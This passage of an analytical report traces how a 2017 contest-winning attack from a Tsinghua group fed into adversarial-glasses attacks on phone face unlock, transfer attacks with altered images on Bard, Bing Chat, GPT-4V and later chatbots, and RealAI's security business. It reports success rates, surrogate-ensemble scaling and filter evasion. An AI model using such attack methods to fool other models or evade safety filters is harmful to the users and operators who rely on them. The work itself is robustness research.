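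The most important omission in Kang's account is a control test with an ordinary print of the owner's eyes. Without one, it is impossible to tell how much the adversarial computation contributed. Face unlock on many Android phones is weak even without an adversarial pattern. According to OECD's *Android Facial Recognition Flaw Allows Unauthorized Access via Photos* (2026), the British consumer group Which? used a printed photograph to unlock 64% of the Android phones it had tested since 2022. IOActive (2022), a security firm, bypassed face unlock on all five Android phones it tested, for at least one participant. These tests involved different phones, so they do not show that a photograph would have unlocked RealAI's 19. But RealAI's glasses carried a printed image of the eye area, and an ordinary print might have worked on some of those phones too.

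The iPhone's resistance fits this explanation, because Apple's face unlock measures the depth of a face, which a flat print can't reproduce. In *Why using face unlock on a phone could be risking your data*, Speight also exempts iPhones, recent Google Pixels and a few "Pro" Android models from the warning.

The result for financial apps would be more serious, if it is correct. A later paper, *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-Spoofing Models*, explains that attacks on face recognition are less practical when a system also uses anti-spoofing, a separate check that the face is real. Kang's report does not establish whether the apps had such a check.

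The idea for the glasses came from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, who published it in 2016, a year before the contest. According to Biometric Update's *CMU researchers develop glasses that dupe facial recognition*, their glasses fooled the commercial system Face++ in 100% of tests, although the researchers had edited the glasses into photographs instead of wearing them. RealAI's advance was to use physical glasses against phones people could buy. It may have used surrogate models to make the pattern, which would connect the work to the 2017 entry, but its published account does not make this clear.

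### Four chatbots in 2023

The group's best-documented product tests involved chatbots that accept images. Google's chatbot Bard began accepting them in July 2023. Two months later, *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether altered pictures would make Bard describe the wrong thing.

Much of the design came from the 2017 contest. Dong and colleagues took 100 images from the contest's dataset, set ε = 16, the contest's maximum, and made the adversarial images on surrogates without querying Bard. The surrogates were three image encoders, networks that turn a picture into numbers that a language model can use. The attack changed each picture to move its encoding as far as possible from the original encoding. HGD was trained to do the opposite, bringing the features of an altered image back towards those of the clean one.

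A second attack, which tried to make the surrogates produce a particular sentence, fooled Bard 10% of the time, compared with 22% for the first. Dong and colleagues suggest that commercial and open models have similar image encoders but very different language models, so an attack on the encoder transfers better.

The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the chatbot got the main object wrong. Bard, for example, described a panda's face as a painting of a woman's face. They sent the same 100 images to three other chatbots. The last column of the table leaves out images that a chatbot refused to describe.

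| Chatbot | Month tested | Fooled | Refused | Fooled, among images described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard (Google) | September 2023 | 22% | 5% | 23% |
| Bing Chat (Microsoft) | September 2023 | 26% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4V (OpenAI) | October 2023 | 45% | 0% | 45% |
| ERNIE Bot (Baidu) | September 2023 | 86% | 0% | 86% |

The chatbots made such mistakes on at most 4% of the original pictures, so the alterations caused nearly all the errors. With only 100 images, though, a measured rate of 22% is compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 31%. Dong and colleagues call Bard the most robust of the four, but whether it beat Bing Chat depends mainly on how one counts refusals. ERNIE Bot was clearly weak however one counts them.

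Testing Bing Chat revealed a defence that the group's benchmarks didn't cover, because nobody outside Microsoft had described it. The chatbot refused 30% of the altered pictures because it detected noise in them, but only 1% of the originals. Refusals also deny users an answer, so if they are counted as successes, an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the service would have succeeded 56% of the time.

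Dong and colleagues also checked whether using several surrogate models helped, as it had in 2017. Images made with one encoder fooled Bard at most 5% of the time, compared with 10% to 15% for two encoders and 20% for all three. The trend agrees with the earlier experiments, but this check used only 20 images, so the number of successes ranged only from zero to four.

Bard had two filters, one that rejected pictures of people and one that rejected violent or pornographic images. With ε = 16, the face filter missed 4% of the altered faces in one photograph collection and 8% in another, which had smaller, lower-resolution pictures. Doubling ε raised these rates to 7% and 38%. The other filter was weaker, missing 36 of 100 altered images. Dong and colleagues write that their attacks can easily evade both filters, which is too strong a claim for the face filter.

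The researchers recommend that companies clean images before a chatbot processes them. This is the general approach behind HGD, but they suggest using newer diffusion models. They think adversarial training takes too much computation for models of this size, makes them less accurate, and may not protect against other kinds of changes to an image. They had not tested a cleaning defence on any of the four chatbots.

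### What OpenAI measured

On Dong's staff page, Tsinghua University calls the momentum method Dong's representative work on attacks. It says "this work" was the first to break through commercial multimodal models such as GPT-4o and Gemini, and that OpenAI used it to evaluate the robustness of o1, a model that reasons at length before answering.

OpenAI used the altered images from the group's Bard study. In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model resists attacks better when it has more time to reason. Most of their experiments used text, but they also showed the group's images to a version of o1 that could process them, listed the possible labels in the prompt, and counted how often the model chose the right one.

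With more reasoning, o1's accuracy rose within a range of about 54% to 60% on the altered pictures and about 88% to 93% on the unaltered ones, leaving a gap of more than 30 percentage points. Since accuracy improved by a similar amount on both sets, the extra time may have made o1 better at recognising pictures in general but no better at resisting attacks. In many of the text experiments, by contrast, the attacker's success fell towards zero.

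Dong and colleagues optimised the images on the three open encoders, one of which was OpenAI's own CLIP, and then sent them to Bard, although Zaremba and colleagues describe them as optimised for Bard. This makes the o1 result more striking, because 16-month-old images made without access to any OpenAI chatbot still caused far more errors than clean ones. But the test was also weak, because nobody had adapted the images to o1, and a determined attacker could probably have done better. Zaremba and colleagues call for stronger image attacks in future work.

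OpenAI did use the group's research on o1, but the staff page links this to the wrong method, MI-FGSM. The Bard images came from a newer attack that combined the group's Common Weakness Attack (CWA) with another team's technique for varying an image's frequencies. OpenAI was measuring the effect of reasoning time, not endorsing MI-FGSM.

### Larger ensembles and newer models

Image transfer attacks still work on commercial chatbots, and by most measures they work better than in 2023. One reason is that attackers use more surrogates. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, a paper from Tsinghua and RealAI with Dong and Zhu among its authors, tested ensembles of up to 64 image classifiers. They aimed for a specific wrong label, the task at which the 2017 entry had transferred so badly, and used a budget of only ε = 8. The success rate followed a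 simple rule:

$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C$$

Here $T$ is the number of surrogates, α depends on the target model, and $C$ depends on the other conditions. Each doubling of the ensemble therefore adds the same number of percentage points to the success rate. If one doubling adds 8 points, going from one surrogate to 64, which is six doublings, adds 48. The rule must stop holding eventually, since the success rate can't exceed 100%.

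Larger ensembles raised attack success against HGD by more than 70% and against adversarially trained models by more than 20%. When Liu and colleagues replaced the classifiers with image encoders of the kind many chatbots use, they fooled GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo over 90% of the time. They also proved that the shortfall from using only $T$ surrogates would shrink in proportion to $1/T$ if the surrogates were independent random draws from all possible models. Real surrogates are not independent, because many share the same training photographs, so Liu and colleagues treat the proof as motivation and rely on the experiments.

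Groups have since reported high success rates with different methods. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reports rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one of its comparisons, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on GPT-4o and 76% on Gemini 2.0, but less than a quarter of the time on Claude 3.5. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports higher rates on later Claude models, with 69.2% on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

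The most recent results, from October 2026, cover three versions of GPT-5.6 as well as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of pictures for each model, ten times as many as the Bard study. In each pair, the attack altered the first picture so that the model would describe the second. It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 45.2% for the best earlier attack. On one version of GPT-5.6, the new attack raised the success rate from 25.0% to 55.7%, so a company that had tested only with the older attack would have thought the model much safer than it was.

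These percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. Many of the newer tests score how closely the chatbot's description matches the target picture, and then count every score above some threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) includes results for a strict threshold of 0.9:

| Model | Success without extended reasoning | Success with it |
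|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.1% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.0% | 4.6% |

These attacks may have been about as effective as those with the 66.7% rate, even though their own rates are much lower. The average match was between 0.41 and 0.61 for the models in the table, and 0.54 in the October tests. If both papers score matches in the same way, most of the difference in rates comes from the threshold. Attacks commonly make a chatbot describe roughly the wrong scene, but they still rarely control the description closely.

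The table is also relevant to OpenAI's finding about reasoning time. Extended reasoning made almost no difference to how well the attack worked on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash, and the attack did slightly better on Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning than without. This would make sense if the attack corrupts the image encoding before reasoning starts, because further reasoning cannot easily recover information the encoder has lost.

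Some evidence suggests that defences are improving. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) altered both pictures and captions and asked models whether the two matched. The small GPT-5 models resisted these attacks better than the small GPT-4.1 models. But the attacks used a single surrogate, and larger ensembles make attacks stronger, so the newer models may not resist a stronger attacker equally well.

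### How much came from the 2017 entry

The face-recognition attack used almost nothing from the 2017 entry's method. It used no surrogate model or gradients, and the paper mentions MI-FGSM only as an example of a different kind of attack. Dong, Zhu and Su worked on both, so their experience may have carried over.

The Bard study is much more clearly connected to the contest. It used the contest's images and budget and several surrogates at once, and CWA keeps a running sum of past movements, as MI-FGSM does. But the parts that made the attack effective in 2023 were mostly newer. When Liu and colleagues compared two versions of CWA, the one based on MI-FGSM succeeded 36% to 69% of the time, and the one that varied image frequencies succeeded 58% to 79% of the time. Using image encoders as surrogates also had no counterpart in 2017.

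The original attack, MI-FGSM, stops making progress with very large ensembles. Liu and colleagues call it "a pioneering method", but found that the gradients of many surrogates point in conflicting directions and cancel out when averaged. CWA avoids this by favouring directions that the surrogates share. The 2017 entry had only eight surrogates, too few for the problem to be serious.

The longest-lasting idea is the 2017 attack paper's analogy between surrogate models and training data. Liu and colleagues cite the paper for this analogy, which led them to test much larger ensembles. In this case, the group's later work grew out of an explanation in its contest paper, not the winning algorithm.

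Dong and colleagues would probably have tested chatbots even without the contest win. Several teams were attacking models that combine images and text in 2023. The Bard study cites one such project from that May, by Pang, Du and other colleagues; Pang and Du had left Tsinghua by then. That project covered open models, and Dong and colleagues then extended the work to commercial ones. They already had an attack and a set of test images from 2017, and Google had a new product to try them on.

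## RealAI's business and what the participants say about the contest

RealAI, the company that used patterned glasses to unlock 19 phones, started in July 2018, nine months after the deadline for the 2017 contest. One of its products tests AI models by attacking them, so any commercial effect of the Tsinghua win should be easiest to find there. But RealAI has also sold many other things, and people from the company and the winning team rarely mention the contest when they explain why they do this work.

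### The company and its people

RealAI began with the backing of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to ChinaVenture's *瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (2026), a report on the company's latest funding. TSAIL belonged to the same institute. Notrice's *AI Technology Provider RealAI Completes New Round of Strategic Financing* (2024) gives the backer's English name as the Institute for AI Industry Research, which is a different Tsinghua body. That institute opened only in 2020, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Research Team*, so it cannot have backed RealAI in 2018. Notrice also prints the backer's correct Chinese name, so the mistake was probably in the translation.

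Tian Tian, the chief executive, came from Zhu's group but is not on the organisers' list of the winning team. Tian's academic page at Tsinghua lists nine papers, all written with Zhu. Six concern crowdsourcing, in which many people label the same data and an algorithm estimates whose answers to trust. Only one, from 2018, is about adversarial attacks, and it targets models that analyse graphs (networks of linked items), not images. Tian finished a doctorate in 2018, so Tian's graduation may explain the company's timing as much as the contest does.

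Zhu's position at RealAI is less clear, because the announcements of the 2024 and 2026 funding rounds do not mention Zhu. The two sides do research together, including the 2024 paper on very large ensembles.

It is also uncertain whether anyone else from the 2017 team worked for the company. Dong and Pang took jobs elsewhere after their doctorates, though either could have had a part-time role at RealAI. The best hint about Dong is in *人工智能安全框架（2020 年）* (Wei, Wei and colleagues, 2020), an AI security framework that a state research institute drew up with RealAI, Baidu, Tencent and two other organisations. It lists Dong in the writing group, along with Zihao Xiao, who had joined TSAIL's team for the 2018 contests. Tsinghua was not one of the contributing organisations, and the list does not show whom each person represented. Dong seems most likely to have represented RealAI, but had also interned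 at Tencent and received funding from Baidu.

RealAI hired at least one person with a record in later contests. Zhe Zhao, a research engineer there, trained at ShanghaiTech University and won an attack contest run by Baidu in 2019. Zhao also came third in the 2021 white-box contest that the Tsinghua group helped organise.

### The products

China Daily (2021) describes a RealAI platform that attacks and defends AI systems, detects deepfakes, and does "privacy computing" (analysing data without exposing it) as its three main functions. RealAI developed most of the platform, with technical support from Tsinghua. The newspaper attributes the platform to "third-generation artificial intelligence", a theory that the senior Tsinghua computer scientist Zhang Bo proposed in response to AI's security problems, and does not mention the contest. It also calls the technology "world-leading", a promotional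 claim given without test results.

The company's testing product, RealSafe, has the name that the Tsinghua group first gave to its academic library. Tests of this kind run known attacks on a model and measure how often they succeed. Craft's *RealAI*, a company profile, lists security testing for AI systems and an "AI firewall", presumably a product that blocks attacks on a model in use. China Daily reports that the platform is used in government, finance, industry and critical infrastructure, but names no clients.

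A client can give the tester its model's weights, and the tester can then run white-box attacks, which give a better estimate of the worst case. A transfer attack like MI-FGSM is more useful when the client has no weights to share, as when a bank has bought its face recognition from another firm. It also helps when a client wants to know what an outsider could do. The winning attack was therefore relevant to commercial testing, but a testing company could have done much of its work without it.

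In June 2024 RealAI released RealBelieve, a tool that detects AI-generated content. Users can upload text, images, video or audio, and a browser plug-in warns them about suspect material as they browse. The tool can also check whether a face in a video stream is real. TMTPOST's *China's RealAI Launches World's First Real-Time AI Content Detection Tool* describes it as the first tool to detect AI content in real time but gives no accuracy figures.

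Experience with adversarial examples is useful for this product because a detector is a classifier, and a forger can alter a fake slightly to get it past one. But the demand came from fraud, so RealAI would have had a reason to build a detector even if nobody at Tsinghua had entered the contest. TMTPOST mentions a Hong Kong company that had lost HK$200 million that February, after a deepfake of one of its leaders deceived an employee in a video conference.

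By then the company was also selling security for large models, the kind behind chatbots. In April 2024 Notrice described two product lines, a "Large Model Security Base" and an "AI-generated Content Detection Base", and said they served more than 300 leading enterprises, including national ministries and banks. Two months later, Tian told TMTPOST that RealAI had served over 100 clients. Both statements could be true, but a chief executive would normally quote the larger number. The two figures may count different things, and neither comes with a list of clients.

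RealAI has also used the RealSafe name for a language model. *RealAI*, the company's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, lists only one model, RealSafe-R1-7B, which generates text. The name suggests a version of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Dong's Tsinghua staff page lists a safety method "applied to the safety alignment of DeepSeek-R1", so the model may have come from joint work with the Tsinghua group.

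In Beijing Youth Daily's *这个团队给AI大模型装“护栏”* (August 2026), Tian said RealAI had built a "red-team" model that attacks widely used large models to find their weaknesses. The company also sells "guardrails", which are meant to keep a model's output trustworthy, controllable and within the rules. Tian said the company hoped to develop security products as AI moves into robots and other physical machines.

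The methods behind these products have little in common with those of the 2017 entry. A red-team prompt can be any text, with no limit like ε, and the tester has to judge whether the answer is harmful, which is harder than checking a label. The practice of attacking a model to learn how it fails carries over, but the whole field shares it.

Like HGD, guardrails add protection to an existing model instead of retraining it, and they could fail in the same way once attackers take them into account. Beijing Youth Daily gives no results for attackers who know about them, so it is impossible to tell how strong the guardrails are.

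### Investors and their money

RealAI was worth 2 billion yuan in July 2021, according to Craft. In April 2024 it announced a "strategic" round whose investors included the Beijing Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Notrice does not give the amount.

In July 2026 RealAI announced two further funding rounds, B1 and B2, which together raised several hundred million yuan. The investors included a digital trade fund belonging to China Merchants Group, a large state-owned company, and a seed fund for Tsinghua alumni. *AI安全技术公司瑞莱智慧完成数亿元B轮融资* (Ke, 2026) reported the rounds in National Business Daily a few hours before ChinaVenture reported them in almost the same words. Both reports probably came from a company statement, so they do not count as independent confirmations.

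The company says it will spend the money mainly on safe and trustworthy large-model systems and on getting businesses to use them. Neither report mentions tests of image models. The Tsinghua connection may have helped RealAI raise money, especially from the alumni fund, but investors in 2026 were funding something quite different from what the team had built in 2017.

### How much of the business comes from testing image models

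RealAI's funding announcements do not break down its revenue, so its product list is the best available guide to where that revenue comes from. The table sorts the products by how closely they seem to depend on adversarial tests of image models.

| Product or function | Described by | Connection with adversarial tests of image models |
|---|---|---|
| Security testing of AI systems | Craft, China Daily | Direct |
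| AI firewall | Craft | Probably direct |
| Detection of AI-generated content | Craft, China Daily, TMTPOST | Partial, because forgers can attack detectors |
| Security for large models | Notrice, Beijing Youth Daily | Partial, with a similar aim but mostly different methods |
| Privacy computing | China Daily | None apparent |
| Financial risk control | Craft | None apparent |
| Management of industrial equipment | Craft | None apparent |
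| A language model for government policy | Notrice | None apparent |

Only two of the eight products have a close connection, and four have no apparent connection. This count is a rough measure, because one product could bring in more money than all the others together. Still, the two product lines Notrice described in 2024 were for large models and generated content, and the 2026 money is going to large models. Testing image models is probably a small part of the business now and was probably a larger part around 2021.

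Some of the unrelated products may come from other research in Zhu's group. Tian published a paper with Zhu on detecting fraud in internet advertising in 2015 and spent time at Ant Financial, a payments company, before finishing the doctorate. That background is much closer to financial risk control than the contest is. The group also worked on probabilistic machine learning, which deals with uncertain predictions and has uses in finance and industry.

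### The win as a credential

Members of the group and their hosts cited the win as evidence of the team's ability. An August 2018 report, which Alibaba Cloud hosts in machine translation, ends with a profile of the laboratory that lists four prizes. The win comes first, ahead of the lung-cancer contest, which had brought $500,000, and prizes for describing pictures in Chinese and for a robot shooting game. GeekPwn also mentioned the three titles when it introduced TSAIL's members in November 2018.

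In the slides for a talk called *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning*, the speaker labels MI-FGSM as the winning solution of the 2017 contest, which is evidence that the method works. The speaker explains why it was developed one slide earlier, describing the trade-off between strength and transfer that momentum was meant to avoid.

Dong has given the win less prominence over time. Dong's 2021 doctoral thesis ends with a list of 17 achievements, the last of which is the win, after 15 papers and a patent. Dong's current Tsinghua University staff page does not mention the win, though it does mention the "AI Security Challenger Program", a competition Dong later organised.

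The staff page groups Dong's work under attacks, defences and benchmarks, in that order, and puts the momentum method, the winning attack, first. The order is not chronological, so it is not evidence that the winning attack led to everything else. The defences on the list date from 2024 and 2025, while ARES, the first of the benchmarks, dates from 2020. The momentum method more likely comes first because it is Dong's best-known work. The page gives its citation count, and according to the page, Google, OpenAI and IBM list the method in their testing platforms.

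China Daily's description of RealAI and the press reports of 2024 and 2026 don't mention the 2017 win. By then, a contest about altered photographs would probably have meant little to a ministry or bank that wanted to protect a chatbot. RealAI's earlier sales material may have mentioned it.

### The reasons they give

The fullest account from anyone on the team is Dong's thesis, which defends black-box attacks as realistic. For example, an attacker trying to fool a phone's face unlock cannot get the weights of its model. Dong concludes that black-box attacks work in more situations than white-box ones and are a more serious threat in practice. The contest also withheld the weights from attackers, but Dong does not cite the contest as a reason, and the chapter on momentum does not mention it.

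In the acknowledgements, Dong credits Zhu with helping to find an interesting research direction at the start of the doctorate, and Su with helping to define that direction and plan the work.

In a written assessment at the end of the thesis, Zhu calls the robustness of deep learning a frontier topic with theoretical importance and wide practical value. Hu, the other senior member of the 2017 team, sat on the committee that examined Dong, and the committee praised the topic in similar terms in its verdict. Neither the assessment nor the verdict mentions the contest.

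Pang opened the slides from about 2021 with the breadth of the field, saying that researchers had found adversarial examples in text, audio, graphs and reinforcement learning as well as in images, and that the number of papers was growing fast. Later in the slides, Pang cited contest results as evidence for adversarial training, having already cited the 2017 results in 2019 when arguing for ensembles. These are the clearest cases of a team member giving contest results as a reason for a research choice, though they explain only Pang's preference for certain methods and not the choice of field.

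In the August 2018 report, the team described adversarial attacks as an important way to assess a model's robustness before it is deployed. This is almost exactly the argument for a testing product, and RealAI had started a month earlier. The timing suggests that some of the winners already saw a practical use for their attacks, though winning may have had nothing to do with it.

Tian's stated reasons are commercial and, more recently, about the dangers of advanced AI. In 2024 Tian told TMTPOST that large models had very few uses in serious settings because nobody would trust them until they were safe and controllable. Tian also cited the fears of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and warned that "we may not get another chance" to address AI safety. These concerns were topical in 2024, so they are little evidence of why the company started in 2018.

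### How much the testimony can show

All of these statements had another purpose. A doctoral student has to justify a topic by its scientific importance, and citing a contest win as the reason to study it would look odd. A supervisor's assessment has to judge the thesis, and a chief executive talking to a reporter wants customers. The contest's absence from their stated reasons and its inclusion in a list of prizes are therefore both only slight evidence of whether it mattered.

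Even a participant who tried to answer the question directly might get it wrong. Dong doesn't know what would have happened if the team had come second in 2017, and people tend to remember their choices as more deliberate than they were. Continuing also had practical rewards, which nobody mentions. TSAIL's three placings in the 2018 online contest were worth $24,000 under GeekPwn's prize rules, while the 2017 contest had offered no prize money.

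Some of the claims conflict with dated sources. The staff page calls ARES the first comprehensive benchmark of robustness for deep learning, although the group had criticised an earlier testing platform, DeepSec, in 2019. The claim is defensible if DeepSec was not comprehensive, but the page does not mention DeepSec. The page is also wrong about which of the group's attacks OpenAI used to test o1.

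The participants' testimony about defences matches the record. The August 2018 report describes two defences from the laboratory, both by Pang and colleagues, that change the loss used in training. One is the detection method from June 2017, and the other keeps the classes far apart inside the network, as Pang's later class-centre loss does. The report does not describe HGD. Less than a year after the win, Zhu's students were presenting a line of work that had begun before the contest.

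Dong's acknowledgement of Zhu also fits the record, because Zhu's group had released that detection paper before the contest opened. But Dong began the doctorate in August 2017, while the contest was under way. Zhu may have guided Dong towards the subject by suggesting the contest, in which case the two explanations are the same. Taking part would then have mattered a good deal to Dong's choice of subject, but winning could not have, since Dong was already working on adversarial examples before the results came out.
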